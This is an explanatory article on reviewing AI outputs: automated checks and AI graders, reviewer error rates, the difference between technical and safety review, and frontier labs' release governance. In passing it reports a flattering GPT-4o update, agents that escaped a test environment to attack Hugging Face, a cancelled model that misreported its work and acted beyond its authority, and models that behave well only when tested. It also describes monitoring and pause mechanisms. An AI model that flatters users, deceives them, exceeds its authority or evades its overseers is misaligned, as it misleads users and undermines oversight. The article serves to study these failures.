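# Quality assurance review of AI outputs: automated checks, human and safety review, and user feedback

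## What is reviewed, by whom, and at what stage?

Quality assurance of AI outputs means checking whether what an AI system produces is good enough to use, and holding it back when it is not. Hospitals review replies to patients drafted by a language model (a program trained to write text), law firms review AI answers to legal questions, and the companies that build the models review new versions before releasing them. The evidence comes from four sources: automated checks; human reviewers, who read the output; safety reviewers, who assess whether the system could cause unacceptable harm even when it works as specified; and users, who report problems.

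Output review means checking one AI output or recommendation, before or after someone uses it. Release review means checking a new model or product version before it goes to users. A clinician reviewing a drafted letter can read the whole letter, but a company reviewing a new model has to judge from a sample how it will behave in future conversations, and the sample may miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no case of it.

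### A drafted reply to a patient

Many clinics let patients send messages through an online portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them.

A hypothetical patient who had knee surgery last week asks whether a swollen calf is normal. The AI drafts a polite reply saying that some swelling is common, that she should keep the leg raised, and that the surgeon will see her in two weeks.

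The draft first passes a format check, in which an ordinary program confirms that the name in the greeting matches the record, the text is not empty and no blank remains unfilled.

The next check is an AI grader, a language model that scores or criticises another model's output. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Stanford. The grader reads the patient's message, the AI-drafted reply and data from the health record, and decides whether the draft contains any error. If it does, the grader picks the matching entries from a list of 59 error codes and gives its reasons. An improved version also receives up to five earlier exchanges in which clinicians answered similar questions. A physician independently labelled 100 of the drafts. The original grader found 29% of the errors the physician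 had marked, counted code by code, and the improved one found 58%. Because only one physician labelled the drafts, some of the grader's misses may be differences of opinion.

The clinician comes third, and can send the draft, edit it or discard it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on a study of 146,000 portal conversations, reports that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply. Their review does seem to filter out worse drafts. Of 1,570 drafts that Chen and colleagues ran through the improved grader, clinicians had used only 132. The grader found 0.27 errors per draft in those, against 0.69 in the discarded ones. Wrong names and incomplete answers were rarer among the used drafts, but some less obvious errors, such as failing to send the patient on to more urgent care, were slightly more common. That difference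 was about one percentage point in a group with only 36 errors, so it rests on very few messages, but a busy reader might be expected to miss such errors. Nothing in the calf-swelling draft is false, for example, but it never tells the patient to get the calf looked at today, and a swollen calf after surgery can mean a blood clot.

If the clinician sends it anyway, the patient is the last check. The clinic may not learn that anything went wrong until she or her family complains, after the harm has occurred.

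### A model update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed a new version of the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Staff tested the candidate on fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers also talked to it at length to catch problems the tests missed.

OpenAI ran separate safety tests. Some were blocking tests, where a failure stops the release, and these dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. It tested for invented facts and deception too, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

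A candidate that reached this stage went into a small A/B test, in which some users got the new version and the rest kept the old one. OpenAI compared the two versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

An update to GPT-4o went through all of these reviews in April 2025. Its results on the test sets looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, which no test in the release process had measured.

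Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar sequence. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers make spot checks, and releases changes to a small "canary" group of users first.

Firms that only build tools on top of such models also need release review. At the law firm Linklaters, data scientists must test every code change against a set of reference answers before they commit it, and an AI grader helps decide whether each output matches. This check is quick. Specialists also occasionally mark language models' answers to 50 hard legal questions, which takes much longer. In the February 2025 round, the best model scored 6.4 out of 10, and 8% of answers cited sources that do not exist.

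### What each source can see

The main advantage of automated checks is volume. Software can apply the same rule to every draft a clinic produces, and over many test cases it can detect shifts too small for a reader to notice. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep replies short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests. Scores dropped by 3% on one of them, a test that could have revealed the problem earlier if anyone had run it.

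An AI grader may also catch errors that human reviewers lack the knowledge to spot. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested a grader for teaching videos against 12 people with teaching experience. One biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The grader flagged the error, but none of the 12 people did.

Human reviewers have context that the file lacks. The Stanford grader was weak on breaches of clinic workflow, which Chen and colleagues attribute to rules that staff know but that the clinic has not always written down. People can also object to something that no test covers yet, as OpenAI's testers did.

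Safety reviewers start with a possible harm and work out what could cause it. They enter prompts an attacker would use, which a colleague checking ordinary answers has no reason to do. For the patient-reply tool, they would ask what happens when a clinician with ninety messages waiting sends the drafts without reading them.

Users work with the product in conditions that no reviewer set up, and they are good at noticing that something is wrong but much less good at identifying the problem. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a session left idle for over an hour would discard its older reasoning once, but a bug made it keep discarding reasoning at every later turn. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Users noticed that the assistant had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic at first found their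 reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

### Counting what a review catches

A *fault*, from here on, is anything in an AI output that its responsible owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, an invented citation or unsafe advice. Three rates describe how well a check deals with faults:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty outputs that the check flags.
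- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags.
- The *escape rate* is the share of all outputs that are faulty and still pass.

Suppose a clinic's model writes 10,000 drafts and 300 of them (3%) are faulty. This rate is invented but plausible. In a 2024 study that Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* summarises, 7% of drafts would have been unsafe if sent unedited. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% reads all 10,000. She catches 180 faulty drafts and misses 120, an escape rate of 1.2% of all drafts. She also flags 485 of the 9,700 sound drafts, so only 180 of her 665 flags (27%) are correct.

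That seems a poor return for a reviewer who is right about 95% of sound drafts. The reason is that sound drafts outnumber faulty ones by more than thirty to one, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a decent success rate on the small one. The rarer the faults, the worse it gets, even if the reviewer's skill stays exactly the same:

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Escape rate |
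|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 400 | 450 | 57% | 4% |
| 3% | 180 | 120 | 485 | 27% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 60 | 40 | 495 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 4 | about 500 | 1.2% | 0.04% |

In the bottom row, someone has to look into about 84 flags to find one fault. Better sensitivity would not help much. When 3% of outputs are faulty, raising sensitivity from 60% to 90% increases the share of flags that are real faults from 27% to 36%, while halving the false-alarm rate increases it to 43%. But only better sensitivity lowers the escape rate, so an organisation has to know whether it is trying to reduce false alarms or missed faults.

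The same arithmetic shows why the share of drafts flagged is a poor estimate of the fault rate, though it is commonly used as one. The reviewer flagged 6.65% of the drafts, more than double the true fault rate of 3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) addresses this problem for language models that label rule-breaking content. It applies a standard correction: subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.0665 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.03, which matches the true rate. The correction requires knowing both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate.

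The table is also too favourable in one respect, because people's skill varies with how common faults are. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the pictures were of cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. Students sorting cells differ greatly from clinicians reading letters, but if the reviewer's performance shifted in the same direction, her sensitivity at 1% faulty might fall to 45% and her false-alarm rate to 3%. Her flags would then be slightly more reliable than in the table (13% real), but she would miss 55 faults instead of 40.

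These calculations require knowing how many drafts are faulty. In ordinary work nobody knows this, because nobody has a record of the faults that a review missed. One way to measure the share of faults that reviewers catch is to add errors on purpose, called *planted faults*. Dong and colleagues did this with their video grader. They replaced some of its scores with wrong ones and showed the results to the 12 experts, who knew that the grader could make mistakes but not that anyone had altered its scores. The experts disagreed clearly with 44% of the 26 planted scores that counted, and with 10% of the correct scores.

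The experts caught blatant planted errors much more often than subtle ones. They caught 29% of scores that were two points off on the five-point scale and 55% of those that were four points off. The researchers had dropped planted errors that a viewer could not have checked from the video alone, so the 44% covers only errors the experts could have found. They may well catch a smaller share of errors that require outside knowledge.

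### A fault needs a standard

*Defect*, from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), quotes the international quality standard ISO 9000:2015, which defines a defect as a "nonconformity related to an intended or specified use". A reviewer cannot find a nonconformity until somebody has stated what the output should conform to.

The reviewer counts a draft as faulty if it contains a wrong statement, as 300 of the 10,000 drafts do. A colleague uses a stricter standard, under which a reply about a new symptom must also say when to seek urgent help. Suppose another 500 drafts, including the calf-swelling reply, are accurate but lack that advice. The colleague would then count 800 faulty drafts. The reviewer flagged 180 of the first 300 and, by luck, about 25 of the other 500, which were false alarms under her own standard. Her sensitivity therefore falls from 60% to 26%, although she reviewed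 the drafts no differently. Both people are careful, and they will keep disagreeing until the clinic decides which standard it wants.

Reviewers can still disagree when they share a written standard. Using the same 59 codes, the Stanford physician marked communication and readability problems in 16 of the 100 drafts, while the improved AI grader marked them in 32. Chen and colleagues think the definitions need adjusting, since the grader kept marking clear instructions as ambiguous. Linklaters gives its markers a formal mark scheme but still calls the marking subjective, although some legal answers are wrong on any reading. Clinicians' ratings of drafted replies to 51 cancer patients' messages also varied in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026).

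Researchers measure this kind of agreement with statistics that allow for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which is used for two raters. Dong and colleagues used a related statistic, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their 12 experts scored the same videos on the same ten written criteria, and their agreement was 0.38. It rose to 0.50 after they saw the AI grader's scores and reasons. Their scores also moved closer to the reference answers, but a single researcher had decided those answers with access to the grader's comments, so some of that improvement may have occurred only because the experts and the researcher had read the same comments.

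## How does a safety review differ from a technical review?

A *technical review* checks whether an output or system meets its specification and works correctly. A *safety review* looks for serious harm that could happen even if it does. Two careful reviewers can therefore disagree about the same system, because it can pass one review and fail the other. A customer-service chatbot that declines every request is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it would fail a technical review. A system that passes the technical review but fails the safety review is more dangerous, because it seems to be working.

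### One dose, two reviews

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to recommend doses of enoxaparin, an injected drug that slows clotting. A common adult dose for treating a blood clot is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, twice a day. A patient has a clot in her leg and a recorded weight of 80 kg, so the tool recommends 80 mg per dose. But that weight is a year old, and she has since lost 20 kg during cancer treatment. She needs 60 mg, so the recommended dose is a third too high, which raises her risk of bleeding, the drug's main danger.

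The technical reviewer works from the specification: take the latest weight on record, multiply it by 1 mg, round to the nearest syringe size, and reduce the dose if the kidneys work poorly. She runs the tool on 500 past records, works out each dose separately, and finds that all 500 match. They would all match even if this patient's record were among them. The reviewer has made no mistake, since the tool follows its specification exactly.

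The safety reviewer starts with the harm, a patient who bleeds because she got too much of the drug, and works backwards through what could cause it. Someone may have typed the weight in pounds, two doctors may have ordered the drug separately, or the weight may be old. For each cause, he looks for a safeguard that would stop the error before it reaches the patient, and he finds none for the old weight. The screen doesn't display the weight, so the doctor who approves the dose has no reason to question it.

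He withholds approval until the developers make two changes. The tool must give no dose if the weight is more than seven days old, and it must display the weight and its date beside every recommendation. Both rules then go into the specification, where the technical reviewer can test them. Much of what safety reviewers find ends up as ordinary technical requirements, which is one reason people confuse the two reviews.

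### The distinction in engineering and medicine

Engineers wrote standards for these reviews long before language models existed. IEEE 1028, a standard for software reviews, describes a technical review as a systematic evaluation by qualified staff, who judge whether the software suits its intended use and note where it departs from specifications and standards. They report to the decision maker who needs the review. "Intended use" is broad enough that a good technical reviewer might have asked how old the weights were, but she would have had to think of the question herself. The safety reviewer found the problem by working through the causes of a known harm.

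ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, has separate names for the two kinds of review. In a *verification review*, engineers check that the work meets its requirements. In a *confirmation review*, someone independent judges whether the work provides convincing evidence that the system will be safe. The standard also grades the reviewer's independence. At the lowest grade, the reviewer only has to be someone other than the author. At the middle grade, the reviewer must come from another team and have a different direct superior. At the highest grade, the reviewer must come from another department or organisation, and the people who did the work must have no control over the reviewer's management, resources or authority over release. The required grade generally rises with the harm that a failure could cause.

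England's National Health Service has two standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the product. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who approves the safety documents.

The *hazard log* is a running record of the ways in which a system could harm a patient and what the organisation is doing about each. An invented entry for the dosing tool might look like this:

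| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Patient receives too much enoxaparin |
| Cause | Weight on record is out of date |
| Possible harm | Serious bleeding, possibly fatal |
| Likelihood before controls | Medium |
| Controls | No dose if the weight is over seven days old; weight and date on screen |
| Evidence | Tests on 500 records; observation of ten doctors using the screen |
| Likelihood after controls | Very low |
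| Owner | Chief pharmacist |

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to safety-critical industries. For the dosing tool, the main claim might be that it is safe enough for adults on wards that weigh their patients every week. Smaller claims support this one, such as that the tool never uses an old weight and that doctors notice when the displayed weight looks wrong. Each needs its own evidence. If the hospital starts using the tool for patients at home, whom nobody weighs, the argument no longer holds, even though the software is the same.

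A safety case also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to give positive reasons for thinking the product is safe. The reviewer can then challenge those reasons. When reviewers only run tests, a product passes if nobody finds a problem.

Still, people can write a safety case as a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave also criticised the outside company that had acted as independent adviser, whose formal independence had not led to closer scrutiny.

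Taken together, the standards and the dosing example suggest five differences:

| | Technical review | Safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does it do what the specification requires? | Could it cause unacceptable harm even so? |
| Evidence | Test results compared with the specification | An argument covering each known hazard, with tests, trials and incident records behind it |
| Independence | A qualified colleague is usually enough | Someone outside the team, and further outside as the possible harm grows |
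| Power to block | Reviewers report defects and a decision maker acts on them | Varies from a required signature to advice that managers can reject |
| After approval | Repeat the tests when the product changes | Keep the hazard log open, watch the system in use, withdraw approval if a new hazard appears |

Safety reviewers differ most in their power to block a release. A clinical safety officer has to approve the safety case, but safety reviewers at an AI company may only be able to make recommendations.

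### Who can stop a model at an AI company

Developers of the most capable models describe their safety reviews in documents called frontier safety frameworks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They say most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are making parts of it a legal requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governance is one of its four headings.

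OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harms and sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards in place during development. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads both reports, judges how much risk remains, and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

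The thresholds do not block a release by themselves either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classified the company's Astra model as the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI added stronger safeguards and released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. The company's leaders decide whether safeguards are adequate, and they would have stopped the launch if they had judged these inadequate.

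OpenAI has since added more points at which a review can stop a model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the group might not review all of them. The company also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European legal rules. When OpenAI (2026) introduced that framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

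Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of three companies' policies, adds that high-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. For models that might pursue goals of their own, the policy called for an "affirmative case", in effect a safety case, that identified the risks and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

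Version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026. It relies on safety roadmaps and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers its models pose. It also weakened the policy's power to block development. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

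In the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" triggers a response plan. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council then review and approve the plan. On paper, this gives them more power than OpenAI's advisory group, since they can refuse approval. However, all of these councils are internal to Google.

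An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development or deployment. Competition can weaken such conditions. Anthropic's change is one example. In another, reported by The Decoder in 2025, OpenAI reserved the option of adjusting its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk did not increase.

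### Safety cases before training continues

All these arrangements were designed mainly around deployment, but a model can do damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that take actions with software tools) escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for the company's latest models intended for release. It also concludes that OpenAI needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

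On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

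The idea was not new. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers could use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The September guidelines go further in describing who does what. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the steps:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains it, and how it monitors it.
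2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

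The individual vetoes are the largest change. Under the Preparedness Framework a worried adviser has to persuade the leadership, while under these guidelines the head of safety could stop a run alone. The gain in independence is smaller, because a dissent report by a close colleague would rank at the bottom of ISO 26262's scale and everyone with a veto is a senior manager at the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't held by one level of management. He welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that they rely on listing risks, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

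The guidelines are also narrow. They cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model by employees or customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The evidence in a safety review is harder to interpret than the evidence for a dosing tool. A calculator that gives the right dose in 500 tests will also give it on the ward, if the inputs are of the same kind. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a model might behave well only during testing. According to The Indian Express, under OpenAI's guidelines developers should track whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds at which this blocks the run.

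This makes checks after approval more important. In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That is a large expense, and a company under pressure to cut costs might be tempted to reduce it.

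### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On the day the guidelines appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse at staying within its authority, pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions.

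Safety tests reportedly stopped this launch, but either problem could also have made the model fail a technical review. An assistant that misreports its own work is defective even if no one gets hurt. According to thezvi's summary of a CNBC interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision in similar terms, calling it part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users.

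The two accounts are compatible, but they affect what the case can prove. It shows that OpenAI will hold back a model because of how it behaves, which is notable because the company had released GPT-6 Astra, with its Critical cyber capabilities, only weeks earlier. The case is much weaker evidence that a safety reviewer at OpenAI can overrule executives who want to launch, because the chief executive publicly supported the decision. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by waiting, since customers already had a model less than a month old.

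### Should the two reviews be separate?

Critics of separating the two reviews worry that some faults will fall outside both. A flattering chatbot can pass a technical review because its answers are correct and well written, and a safety review because it won't help anyone build a weapon. Defenders reply that safety reviewers who lack independence give in as soon as a launch date approaches. The evidence on both sides consists of individual cases, mostly from OpenAI, rather than controlled comparisons of how many faults escape joint and separate reviews.

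The best evidence for the critics is OpenAI's own admission, after it withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users, that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for known safety risks. Some of its researchers were already studying problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI promised that it would now treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is consistent with that promise.

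But OpenAI closed the gap by giving its safety reviewers a longer list of faults to look for, and kept the two reviews separate. So the episode supports making someone responsible for catching each kind of fault, which is possible whether the reviews are separate or merged.

The defenders' most direct evidence comes from the months before the Hugging Face attack. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives set the warnings aside to meet release deadlines. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and takes such reports seriously. The emails, which *The New York Times* saw, are good evidence that release deadlines took priority on that occasion. It is less certain that an independent reviewer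 with a veto would have prevented the attack, since that reviewer might also have approved the tests.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, has made a similar complaint. In an October 2026 essay, summarised in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wants AI companies to have redundant protections like those at nuclear power plants. This is one person's judgement, though few people have worked on as many of these reviews.

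Two other episodes are harder to use because the parties dispute the facts. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, who then warned in an open letter that this could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI says the researchers had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Whoever is right, internal safety reviewers, unlike outside ones, can lose their jobs at the company whose launch they are reviewing.

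The critics object to which faults a review covers, while the defenders care about whom the reviewer answers to. The hospital could satisfy both by making its clinical safety officer responsible for checking for unreliable or flattering behaviour as well as overdoses, without having her report to the manager who wants the tool on the wards by Monday.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements to bring in outside reviewers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.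 Apollo cannot publish anything that rests on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi thinks the partners are well chosen but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

These assessors come from separate organisations, as the top grade of ISO 26262 allows, but their influence comes from what they can publish, and OpenAI still decides what to release. They can also do little about the commercial cost of delay. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* summarises a later proposal in which OpenAI called for capability thresholds shared by all the leading developers. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold, so that careful companies would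 not lose business to the rest.

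## What do automated checks catch, and what do they miss?

Automated checks differ mainly in how much information they need. A format rule uses only the output, while an AI grader also needs a description of good work and enough knowledge to apply it. Checks that use more information can catch more kinds of fault, but their results are less reliable.

### Rules, tests, sources and classifiers

A *format or rule check* passes an output if it meets conditions written in advance. The clinic's format check would catch a wrong name in the greeting but pass the calf-swelling reply, because no rule covers missing advice.

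Software teams apply the same idea in static analysers, which scan code for known dangerous patterns without running it but raise many false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best filter built on a language model correctly classified 93–94% of the alarms on industrial code. That saves people a lot of reading, but the filter only receives alarms the analyser has raised, so it can't catch a bug that matches none of the analyser's patterns.

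An *executable test* runs the software on an input for which the tester knows the right answer, and the software passes if its result matches. A test that gives a dosing tool a weight of 80 kg and expects 80 mg will catch a misplaced decimal point, but not a mistake in the expected answer itself. The enoxaparin tool passed its tests because both the tool and the tests relied on the recorded weight being right.

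A simple *source check* looks up a claim's citation in a database and fails it if no matching record exists. That would catch invented sources like those Linklaters found, but it would pass a real court ruling that decided the opposite of what the answer claims. A stricter version retrieves the source and has a language model judge whether it supports the claim, but it still passes a claim that accurately repeats a mistaken source. *HalluJudge* (2026) does something similar for code review, checking whether an AI-written comment fits the code it refers to.

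A *trained classifier* for harmful content learns from many examples people have labelled harmful or harmless. It takes text, often together with the request that prompted it, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Software blocks the text if the number is above a threshold, say 0.8. Because the classifier learns patterns rather than exact phrases, it can catch a threat in wording that nobody thought to list.

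But the filter judges a text by how closely it resembles other texts. A nurse's question about the lethal dose of paracetamol may resemble a request for help with self-harm, while the calf-swelling reply resembles thousands of harmless letters. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would block more harmful texts, but it would also block more nurses' questions and would probably still let the calf-swelling reply through.

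### How an AI grader reaches a verdict

Catching that reply takes something closer to judgement. A clinic could set up an AI grader for it as follows:

1. **Rubric.** The clinic writes down what it wants. A reply about a new symptom after surgery must say when to seek urgent help, and scores 0 for no such advice, 1 for vague advice and 2 for clear advice.
2. **Prompt.** Software puts the rubric, the patient's message and the draft into one request, and asks the model to give its reasons and then a score.
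3. **Reference answer.** If the clinic has a good reply to a similar question, it can add that for comparison.
4. **Score.** The draft gets 0, because it never mentions urgent help.
5. **Threshold.** The clinic has decided that anything below 2 fails.
6. **Action.** Software holds the draft back and shows the clinician the grader's reasons.

The same model could have approved the same draft if its rubric had covered only politeness and factual accuracy. A grader also cannot catch a fault that depends on facts it was not given, such as a reply that sends the patient to a clinic that closed last week.

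Giving graders a reference answer narrows the question they have to judge. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, had graders decide whether a comment on code described a bug that people had already confirmed. Three graders from different companies agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95). Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, also asked graders whether comments were useful in other ways, a vaguer question. One of their three graders, GPT-5.4, rated more comments useful than the other two did for all nine systems tested.

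The threshold for a match can matter as much as the grader. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Wu (2026) used a grader to decide whether AI comments on 20 draft papers raised the same concerns as the human reviewers. The grader scored each pair of comments from 0 to 1 for similarity. Wu counted 0.65 or more as the same concern and 0.35 to 0.65 as a partial match, and treated both as catches. The AI comments caught 576 of 687 human concerns, or 84%. The median score of those catches was 0.65, and a quarter of them scored 0.55 or less. Accepting only full matches would have turned between a quarter and a half of the catches into misses, lowering the result to between 42% and 63%.

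### Length, order and the grader's own style

Graders also respond to features that have little to do with quality. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lists three biases documented in earlier research: graders favor longer answers, favor their own writing, and are affected by the order of the two answers they compare.

Automated graders may give padded answers higher scores because padding can look like thoroughness. An organisation can test for this by having someone double the length of an answer without adding information, then checking whether the score goes up. However, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied AI comments on public software projects and found that developers were less likely to act on long ones. Some of the long comments may have described harder problems, but a team that used a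 grader that rewards length to improve its AI reviewer could end up with comments that programmers skip.

When a grader compares two answers side by side, their order can affect which one it picks. Suppose the old and new versions of a model are equally good, but the grader picks whichever answer comes first 60% of the time. A company that always shows the new version first will see it win 60 to 40 and may conclude that the model improved. Running every pair in both orders brings the result back to 50–50. It also shows which verdicts flip with the order, which the company can count as ties.

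A preference for its own style is harder to isolate, because a model's answers may really be better. Kim and colleagues' results include a rough indication of how unevenly a grader can treat different models. Scientists in their study rated AI-written criticisms of research papers, and the researchers then built an AI grader to apply what they describe as the same standard:

| Who wrote the criticisms | Fully good, according to scientists | Fully good, according to the AI grader |
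|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50% | 53% |

The grader ranked the models in the same order as the scientists did, but it gave GPT-5.2 a 36-point lead over Gemini, compared with the scientists' 10 points. The two columns cover slightly different sets of papers, which may explain part of this difference. They also don't show whether the grader was responding to style, length or something else. Leniency alone wouldn't explain the larger lead, because it would have applied to all three models.

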